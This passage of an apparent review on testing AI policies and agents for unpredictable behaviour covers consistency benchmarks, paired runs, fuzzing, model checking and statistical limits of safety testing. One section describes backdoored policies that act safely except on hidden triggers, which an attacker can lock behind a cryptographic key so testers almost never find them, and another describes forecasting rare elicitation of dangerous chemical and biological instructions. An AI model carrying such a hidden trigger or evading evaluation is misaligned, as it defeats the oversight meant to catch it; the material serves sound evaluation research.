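| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
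| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

For the best models, asking the same question four times lowers the score only slightly. Most of the drop comes from requiring all four variants, because one wrong answer to any of them fails the whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra fails few questions, and it fails nearly all of those every time. The top five models as a group are less consistent. In four tries, they failed about 2% of questions every time and had mixed results on roughly another 2%, so variation from run to run accounts for a large part of the fall to 86%. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions with mixed results.

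About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all 16 runs from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. Some of Claude Fable 5.2's failures were refusals or answers cut off by a length limit. Counting those as correct would raise its score from 73.7% to 76.9%.

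These figures don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Human volunteers correctly answered 91% of the sample they saw, but nobody tested whether they would answer correctly 16 times in a row.

### When variety helps

Inconsistency can be useful if there is a way to pick out the good attempts. Given five tries, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of its coding tasks at least once, compared with 34.4% in a single run. Coding suits this approach because automated tests can reject a bad fix before anyone uses it. A second attempt doesn't help a support agent that has already paid a refund by mistake.

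Randomness may also improve single attempts. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. But models at temperature zero also tend to repeat themselves, as Hydari and Iqbal describe, so randomness may help only by breaking the repetition. Devstral-2, however, did equally well at its usual temperature and at zero.

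Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen changes slightly. Their results only partly support this, since removing the randomness hurt one model and helped two.

Disagreement between runs can also be a sign of mistakes. In Mehta's experiment, 82% to 87% of answers were correct, depending on the model, on questions where the agent took at most two different paths in ten runs. With four or more paths, 41% to 65% were correct. Hard questions cause both variety and errors, and the link weakened once Mehta took difficulty into account. Requiring three runs to agree before answering still raised the accuracy of three of the models from 74% to 82% to between 87% and 88%, but left about 40% to 45% of questions unanswered. A majority vote helped far less, because many mistakes were the same in every run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of errors were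 on questions where the agent hardly varied its path, so a check for disagreement would miss most of them.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't offer the same ideas every time, and an agent that can do a task in several ways may cope better when one of them is blocked. They say developers can give consistency less weight, or none, when the task calls for variety.

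### Will better models solve the problem?

Unless they always succeed, two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to use safely. Rabanser and colleagues agree that measuring consistency separately would be unnecessary at 100% accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they argue that agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

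Newer results support the optimists on simple questions. The share of questions answered correctly at least once in four tries exceeds the share answered correctly all four times by 31 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but by only 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. Long tasks are more demanding because small error rates add up. An agent that can't correct its mistakes and gets each of 100 necessary steps right 99.9% of the time completes only about 90% of its tasks.

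Repeatable failures are easier to manage than random ones only if the operator knows where they occur. Among the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail its close variants. In most families of four variants where a model failed at all, it failed just one and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants produced almost no failures. An operator could therefore repeat a test question many times, get the right answer every time, and have no warning that the model would fail a slightly different question.

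## Which tests can reveal unpredictable behaviour before deployment?

To find out what a policy would do in a slightly different situation, a developer can change the situation, compare several policies, search for failures, or have a computer check every state the policy can reach.

### Two runs from almost the same start

A *paired-run test* measures how strongly a policy reacts to differences too small for its sensors to detect. The developer copies a starting state in the simulator, shifts the copy by less than the sensor error, and runs the frozen policy from both. For a language-model agent, the developer slightly rewords the request instead.

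The two runs must have identical conditions apart from the shift. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random number the simulator will draw. With the same key, a random gust of wind hits both robots at the same step. The developer should also repeat the original run without any shift. If the repeat doesn't match the original exactly, the simulator is adding differences, as CARLA did after collisions, and the developer has to measure those before attributing any difference to the policy.

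A reasonable design for the Walker uses 100 starting states, 20 shifted copies of each, and runs of 1,000 steps. That is 2 million simulated steps for the shifted runs and 100,000 for the originals. The running time depends on the simulator. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports about 445,000 random tests of up to 300 steps on a simulated two-legged robot in 12 hours, or roughly 3,000 steps a second. At that speed, the whole design takes about 11 minutes. The paper's tests in CARLA ran at 11 steps a second at most, so the same design would take more than two days.

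For each pair, the developer records when the paths separate, when the total rewards separate, and whether one robot falls while the other stays up. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as separation, based on the robot's job. If people will work nearby, the threshold for paths might be 5 cm at any joint.

Suppose the paths separate in 1,900 of the 2,000 pairs, typically around step 60, but the total rewards differ by more than 5% in only 40 pairs, all from the same three starts. Nobody could forecast this robot's exact position for long, but its total reward is predictable from the other 97 starts. The developer should report results by start, because 20 copies of one start tend to behave alike and don't count as 20 independent tests. An average over all the pairs would also hide the three bad starts.

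Repeating the paired-run test with shifts a tenth as large shows how much a better sensor would help. In a chaotic loop, it may help very little. Unlike the standard way of estimating the Lyapunov exponent, the paired-run test never moves the copies back together, so it also shows how large the gap between them becomes.

The test doesn't cover hard pushes or situations that the 100 starts don't lead to. A policy with the wrong goal can pass it perfectly, since both copies of a CoinRun agent would run past the coin.

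It also needs a simulator, because nobody can copy the exact state of a real robot. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note that repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently, partly because lighting and object placement are hard to control. To predict the result of each real trial, they simulated 20 starts with the object placed within a 2 cm square around its real position, then averaged the scores. The spread of those 20 scores would have served as a rough paired-run test without any further simulations.

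Pairs of starts can also expose clear mistakes when one start is easier than the other. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They found more than 100 starts that the policy handled even though it failed when the pole began closer to upright. Some of these failures may not be real mistakes, because a pole that is already swinging back towards upright could be more likely to overshoot if it starts closer to upright.

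The Gimitest paper presents a free testing tool of the same name. The tool wraps the two functions most simulators share, which start a run and advance it by a step, so testers can use their own code to change or record anything before and after each call. The tool can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied its use with separate simulators such as CARLA.

### Several policies in the same state

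A paired-run test covers only one policy, so it can't show whether another training run would have produced different behaviour. To find out, the developer trains several policies with different seeds, or keeps several snapshots from one training run, and gives them all the same states.

Comparing only the policies' actions takes little compute. The developer collects a list of states, computes what each policy would do in each one, and ranks the states by how much the actions differ. Many of these differences won't matter, since a single training update can change the preferred action in about 9% of states without affecting the score. The developer therefore runs every policy onwards from the states with the most disagreement and compares the outcomes.

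The choice of states is crucial. For example, a developer would discover the difference between the two door-route hospital robots described earlier only if the list included a closed door.

Software engineers call this approach *differential testing*. It is useful because nobody has to define the right answer, which is hard to do for six torques in an unfamiliar pose. But a disagreement only marks a state as worth inspecting, since both actions may be fine or both may be wrong.

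Betten and colleagues measured how far failures depend on the individual policy. They trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games and used a search program to collect at least 20,000 states per game in which the best policy soon lost. They kept states that at least one other policy had survived and tested them on 20 further policies of similar strength. On average, the states defeated 24% of these policies in Breakout, 42% in Asterix, 50% in Seaquest and 88% in Space Invaders. A different seed would therefore usually have avoided the failure in Breakout but not in Space Invaders.

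The researchers use disagreement to build a set of tests that a team can reuse on every new policy. They score each state $x$ with $m$ policies:

$$\mathrm{difficulty}(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one passes}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if all fail}\end{cases}$$

When 15 policies were used to score the states, about 41% of the 20 other policies failed in the chosen states in Breakout, up from 24%. In the other games, the failure rate rose by about 5 to 11 percentage points. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of scoring policies, but each extra policy makes the chosen states harder by a smaller amount than the one before.

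Choosing only the hardest states works badly, because they tend to resemble each other. Among the 2,500 hardest states in Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of the passes, so the set mostly tested what that policy did well. Betten and colleagues avoid this by sorting states into categories and keeping the hardest in each.

A reusable test set is especially helpful to a team retraining a policy already in service, because the team can compare the old and new versions on the same tests. But disagreement between policies can't reveal a mistake they all make. A state where every policy fails gets a difficulty score of zero, because the software can't tell whether the failure was avoidable.

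### Searching for failures

Ordinary testing may never reveal a rare failure, so *adaptive stress testing* trains a second program to cause one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how this program controls disturbances in a simulator, such as wind or other traffic, while the policy under test responds. At each step, the simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The program earns reward for causing a failure with probable disturbances.

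The method works because the probability of a whole sequence of disturbances $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

If each step's reward is the logarithm of that step's probability, and the program receives a large penalty for ending a run without a failure, the most likely path to failure has the highest return. Suppose either a one-in-a-million gust or three moderate gusts in a row, each with a one-in-20 chance, would knock the Walker over. The three moderate gusts together have a one-in-8,000 chance, so the program learns to send those.

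*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The paper's version can also steer a simulator whose internal state is hidden, by choosing its random seeds. It found several categories of near mid-air collision, which were reported to the ACAS X team. The paper also compares the prototype with the existing system, TCAS, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. A team that wants to replace an older controller could make the same kind of comparison.

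Stress testing shows how a policy is likely to fail, but not how often it fails overall. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) estimates the failure rate while still concentrating on dangerous situations. Since a good policy fails too seldom to learn from, the method trains a failure predictor on related but weaker agents, such as earlier versions of the same policy. The tester then picks situations that the predictor rates as risky and corrects for having picked them. The standard correction, *importance sampling*, is

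$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of that situation in normal use, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. If icy floors make up one run in 1,000 in normal use but half of the tests, each failure on ice counts as 0.002 of a failure.

On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, this approach estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. It depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final policy. If the final policy has a weakness that they lacked, the predictor won't help the tester find it. The correction also requires the tester to know how common each situation will be in deployment.

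### Fuzzing compared with random testing

*Fuzzing* tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, often made by altering earlier ones. For a policy, an input is usually a starting state or a description of the surroundings. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks. The policies had to rock a car up a hill (MountainCar), walk a two-legged robot over rough ground (BipedalWalker) and drive a car through a city (CARLA). They failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests respectively. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the average number of crashes and, for CARLA, the number of groups of similar crashes.

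| Method | How it chooses tests | Crashes, MountainCar | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Groups of crashes, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | At random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Favours starts where a change alters the reward a lot | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures that differ in behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | Generates starts unlike normal ones | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
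| CureFuzz | Favours situations that are new to it | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task. It favours starting states where a change greatly alters the return, which a paired-run test would also flag. But random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, because it spends no time choosing the next test. Kang and colleagues note that researchers often leave random testing out of their comparisons.

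The crash counts make the fast methods look better than they are. Two crashes count as different if either the start or the path differs at all, so a method can reach a large total by finding the same weakness repeatedly. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA fell into only two groups. The standard deviation of its CARLA total across the five repeats was also more than half the mean, so its lead in city driving is uncertain.

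Crashes per test also matter when the simulator is slow. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. QDFuzz found fewer crashes in total because it ran fewer tests in the 12 hours. If running a test took much longer than choosing it, QDFuzz could find the most crashes.

The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting states, so when one method stops finding failures, another may still find many. Gross and colleagues saw something similar when they used Gimitest to vary the initial force on a simulated lunar lander. An evolutionary search and a fuzzer each found tight clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the force pushed the lander down and to the right.

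Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same task, so that impossible tasks were excluded. This is a sensible use of disagreement between policies, but it also excludes avoidable crashes on tasks that both policies fail.

They then retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes that each method had found. In the policy retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes produced a policy in which all six methods found fewer, with reductions from 2% to 80%. A team that repairs a policy should therefore check the repair with a different search method from the one that found the problem.

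All these searches need a definition of failure. A robot that does something bizarre without crashing passes every test in the table.

### Checking every reachable state

In a small enough environment, a developer can calculate what a policy will do instead of sampling its behaviour. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) combines reinforcement learning with Storm. Storm is a *model checker*, a program that computes exact probabilities in a system with finitely many states. Researchers used COOL-MC to map the behaviour of the 100 taxi networks described earlier.

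The developer supplies the policy, a complete model of the environment and a question such as "What is the probability of ever reaching a collision?" COOL-MC then builds the same kind of map as in the taxi experiment, covering the states that the policy can reach. According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, it skips any state that can't affect the answer. Storm computes the probability from the map.

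Because the policy has already chosen an action in every state, the map contains only chance events. If $x_s$ is the probability of eventually reaching a collision from state $s$, then

$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,x_{s'}$$

where $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. A collision state has $x=1$, and a state from which no collision is possible has $x=0$. The rest is a set of linear equations.

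Suppose the hospital robot is at the top of the stairs. At each time step it has an 89% chance of passing safely, a 10% chance of having to wait for someone and try again, and a 1% chance of falling. Its overall probability of falling, $x$, satisfies $x=0.01+0.10x$, so $x=0.01/0.9$, or about 1.11%. A test of 100 trips would include no falls about a third of the time, but the risk always appears in the calculation.

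Developers can also use COOL-MC to answer an exact version of the paired-run question. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish readings of 4, 5 and 6. The developer groups these readings, and the software allows any action the policy would choose at any of the three. Storm then calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of success that these choices permit. If even the lowest is acceptable, errors within the group can't do serious harm.

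Exact answers let testers compare versions of a policy without sampling noise. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes one input at a time from a policy that chooses treatments in a simplified model of intensive care, and computes how much each removal lowers the patient's probability of survival. The input whose removal lowered survival most was also the one that a separate measure ranked most important in 93.4% of states.

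That model has only hundreds of states, while the taxi's full environment has 72,064. Each additional number in the state multiplies the total. Dividing each of the Walker's 18 numbers into just ten levels would give $10^{18}$ combinations, and a computer that processed a million a second would need more than 30,000 years to go through them. Exploring only the states that the policy reaches saves a lot of work for a taxi on a grid, but it would probably save less for a chaotic robot, whose motion keeps reaching new states. Cameras make the problem far worse, because every pixel adds another number to the state.

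The answer is also exact only for the model of the environment. If the model doesn't include a closed door, the calculation won't show what the robot does when it meets one.

### Testing real robots with few trials

Physical tests need no model, but someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual limit for robot arms at 10 to 60 trials. Researchers have recently looked for ways to learn more from each trial.

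One way to reveal unpredictable behaviour is to choose trials more carefully. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied an object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. After each trial, a statistical model estimates the policy's score for every untried combination and the uncertainty of each estimate. The software then picks the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most. The researchers checked the method against 2,331 real trials on three tasks. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically saved 20 to 40 of them compared with random testing.

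The main model they describe, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores. It measures the similarity of two conditions $x$ and $x'$ as

$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\!\left(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale and $\ell_i$ is how far factor $i$ has to change before the score is likely to be different. This is a reasonable assumption for a policy that gradually gets worse as the table rises. It suits a policy badly if moving a cup by a centimetre turns success into failure, because the model will smooth over the change.

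*Predictive red teaming* tries to find weaknesses without any trials in the new conditions. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to change photographs of a robot's normal starting scenes, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting. They measured how far each edited picture was from the normal ones in the policy network's internal representation, and flagged pictures beyond a certain distance. They set that distance so that the share of normal pictures flagged matched the robot's normal failure rate, about 35%. If the software flags 90% of the pictures with a particular change, the predicted success rate under that change is 10%.

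The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with 12 kinds of change and two policies. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The software correctly predicted that table height would matter much more. Its average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The researchers attribute these errors largely to noise in the roughly 20 real trials per condition. Noise could explain most of the 10 points, since chance alone would cause an average error of about 9 when the true success rate is 50%, but it leaves much of the 19 unexplained.

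This method examines only the first picture of each run, so it can't reveal problems that build up as the robot moves. It also misses changes that don't show in a picture, such as an object that is heavier but looks the same.

### Learned simulators

A *learned simulator*, or world model, is a network trained on robot videos to predict what the cameras will show after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images instead of real ones. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy this way and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks.

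It also let the researchers try scenes that would be dangerous to set up. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. The researchers then staged both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. But the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and the predicted success rates were too low.

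Later simulators are also good at ranking policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies using 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies exactly as a conventional physics simulator did, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points in the success rate.

The predicted success rates themselves are less dependable, and they err in both directions. The comparison model in *PrimeSim* underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly higher than real ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other simulators often showed a robot completing a task after a grasp that had failed. Its own training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. A fixed correction therefore won't work for every simulator.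 *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the person or program judging the videos also makes mistakes. It also says that developers need to recheck the simulator whenever they update the policy, because the new version may reach states where nobody has tested the simulator's accuracy.

In some of these tests, the policy can't respond to the simulated images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, but its simulator received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so small errors in the images couldn't change the next action the way they would in a closed loop.

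All of these comparisons use averages over many runs. A simulator can match a policy's success rate but mispredict which runs succeed, and Badithela and colleagues describe predicting the result from a particular start as extremely challenging. For now, learned simulators are better suited to choosing between policies and suggesting scenes for real tests than to paired-run tests, where the video model rather than the policy may cause two simulated runs to diverge.

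Badithela and colleagues found a way to use an imperfect simulator safely. They run $n$ trials both on the real robot and in simulation, run another $N$ in simulation only, and correct the simulated average by the typical error:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the real score and $f_i$ is the simulated score. If all the simulations average 0.72, but in the paired trials the simulator averages 0.70 and the robot averages 0.60, the estimate is 0.62.

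The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. With a correlation of 0.72 between paired scores, the method saved more than 25% of the real trials needed for an equally precise estimate. With 0.59 it saved more than 20%, and with a correlation near zero it saved nothing. The result is still an average, so it can't show whether the robot occasionally does something terrible.

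### Matching the test to the problem

The right test depends on which kind of unpredictability worries the developer.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs from one start | Results or paths that vary from run to run | Many runs of one policy | Reactions to any change in the situation |
| Paired runs | Sensitivity to differences too small to measure | A simulator that can copy states | Large disturbances, or a consistent pursuit of the wrong goal |
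| Comparison of several policies | Behaviour that depends on the seed or snapshot | Several trained policies and varied states | Mistakes that all the policies share |
| Stress testing and fuzzing | Rare failures | A fast simulator and a definition of failure | Strange behaviour that doesn't count as failure |
| Model checking | The exact probability of a chosen event, however rare | A small, complete model of the environment | Anything absent from the model |
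| Carefully chosen real trials | Conditions in which a robot does badly | Around 100 physical trials | Abrupt changes between similar conditions |
| Predictive red teaming | Weaknesses when a scene looks different | Normal images and access to the network | Invisible changes, and problems that build up during a run |
| Learned simulators | Which policy does better on average, and some unsafe actions | Robot videos and real trials for comparison | Results of individual runs, and problems in long tasks |

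## How much testing is enough, and what can it not rule out?

Suppose a Walker gets through every run of a test without falling. If its true chance of falling is $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record over $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. That probability drops to 5% when

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After $n$ runs with no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

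Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. At the simulator speeds given in the last section, 30,000 runs of 1,000 steps would take less than three hours for a simple two-legged robot and about a month in CARLA. Sixty clean trials on a real robot arm rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

To pass such a test reliably, a policy has to be much safer than the rate the developer wants to rule out. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Even one that fails once in 100,000 runs has only a 74% chance. The developer could plan from the start to allow one failure, but the test would then need about 47,000 runs.

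Measuring a small failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about 10 million random tests. When they tested language models on maths problems, the errors clustered. In one type of problem, about 82% of a model's errors came when the fraction 2/7 appeared. By testing such numbers more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. This precision can matter when choosing a model. On another type of problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

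### When deployment differs from the test

Medical researchers also use the rule of three when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients were in the trial. Similarly, if a robot test counts only falls, 30,000 runs without one give no upper bound on how often the robot steps on someone's foot.

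The rule also assumes that runs in deployment resemble those in the test. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, researchers can apply it to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. Suppose 300 of the Walker's 30,000 clean runs were on wet floors. The limit for wet floors is then 3/300, or 1%, the limit that matters to a customer whose floors are always wet. If none were on wet floors, the test gives no limit for that customer. Retraining the policy also resets the count of clean runs to zero.

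Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly a rare situation can mislead a tester. An unsafe policy behaves exactly like a safe one except in certain trigger situations. These make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test runs and a larger share $\delta$ of deployment. If a trigger raises the expected harm by $L$, then after $m$ random tests, any method of estimating the harm in deployment has an average error of at least

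$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for either the safe policy or the unsafe one. For example, imagine a Walker that always falls on ice and never falls elsewhere. Ice appears in one test run in 100,000 but in half of all runs in deployment. The Walker has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 test runs without a fall. The formula gives an error of at least nine percentage points, and the true failure rate is 50%.

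A tester who thinks of ice can test on ice. But Srivastava also proves that choosing tests carefully doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered among the possible inputs with no pattern. Each test then has the same chance of hitting one, regardless of earlier results. An attacker could make the search even harder by hiding the trigger behind a cryptographic function. Someone with the key could then set it off every time, while a tester without the key almost never would. Accidental failures, such as the clustered maths errors, are often easier to find.

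### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, although a policy may have come close to failing many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict what a model will do when it receives far more prompts than anyone tested. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply shows a particular harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will probably pass a single test, but its elicitation probability of 0.0001 shows that the model can still produce the harmful behaviour.

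The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert that score back into a probability.

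The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so that $-\ln p$ falls by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

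Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

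The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful reply, the risk grows with the number of prompts. If each of a million prompts independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues' method can also forecast this total risk.

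They assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models. They trace forecast errors to several causes. Chance variation in the test scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high. Forecasts are too low if the true scores curve upwards away from the line, and can be far too low if deployment contains a rare kind of input that did not appear in the test.

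Schwarzer and Niekum also built a small navigation task to show this last problem in a reinforcement-learning policy. About 0.15% of its layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no traps, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has a 94% chance of including some. The policy's performance without traps may be no guide to its performance with them, in which case no method of extrapolating from the test results can help. They also prove that the test and deployment distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures and still have very different worst cases.

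Predicting the results of very many attempts from a few is difficult even for a single task. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found statistical flaws in the standard methods, especially when there is little data.

### One odd branch among a thousand

Forecasting works only if there are near misses to measure. In June 2026, Shihab and colleagues analysed an environment that has none, a simpler version of the many-room environment described earlier. Each run starts at a junction, where the agent is randomly assigned to one of $M$ equally likely branches. In every state along a branch, the agent chooses action 0 or action 1. As in the rooms, the choice affects neither the reward nor what happens next, so every policy is optimal.

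The developer has deployed one of $M$ candidate policies. Policy $i$ takes action 1 in every state of branch $i$ and action 0 on all other branches. The auditor knows the candidates and wants to find out which one was deployed. The auditor can name any state and learn exactly what the policy does there, without reaching that state in a run.

To prove that this takes many queries, suppose the deployed policy is equally likely to be any of the $M$ candidates and the auditor makes $n < M$ queries.

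1. A query on any branch except the special one returns action 0. Until the auditor finds the special branch, every answer is the same, so earlier answers can't guide the search.
2. The $n$ queries cover at most $n$ branches, so the chance that they include the special one is at most $n/M$.
3. If they miss it, at least $M-n$ candidates remain and nothing distinguishes them. A guess is right with probability at most $1/(M-n)$.

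The total chance of a correct answer is therefore at most

$$\frac{n}{M}+\frac{M-n}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{M-n}=\frac{n+1}{M}$$

Choosing the queries at random doesn't help, because that amounts to picking at random among fixed plans, none of which can exceed the limit. With 1,000 branches, 100 queries give about a 10% chance of identifying the policy, and a two-thirds chance takes at least 666 queries.

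Querying the policy at chosen states still takes fewer tests than watching ordinary runs. Random runs revisit some branches, so by the rule of three an auditor needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the special branch. An auditor who never queries the same branch twice needs 949 queries for the same chance.

The paper's title calls this kind of auditing exponentially hard because the number of queries grows exponentially with the *capacity* of the set of policies, not with the size of the environment. Capacity here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate policies. A set of 1,024 policies has a capacity of 10, and each increase of 1 doubles the number of queries. Shihab and colleagues' construction with 1,000 branches has about 16 million states, but one query per branch is enough. The search becomes impractical when the branches are combinations of conditions, such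 as a wet floor, dim light and a heavy load. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

### Large sets that are easy to audit

Auditing is hard when each policy differs from the others in only a few states. Having many equally good policies isn't enough to make it hard. If a query in any one state can give an unusual answer for at most $b$ of the $M$ candidates, the chance of identifying the policy after $n$ queries is at most $(nb+1)/M$. With the hidden branches, $b$ is 1. When $b$ is large, the bound is too weak to be useful.

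Shihab and colleagues use the shortest paths across a grid as a counterexample. An auditor asks what the policy does in the starting square, follows that move, and asks again in the next square. The first answer rules out half of the paths, and the auditor knows the whole route by the time the path reaches the far corner. The table compares sets of similar size.

| Hidden branches: number of policies | Queries for a 90% chance | Grid: number of shortest paths | Queries to be certain |
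|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 57 | 70 | 8 |
| 256 | 230 | 252 | 10 |
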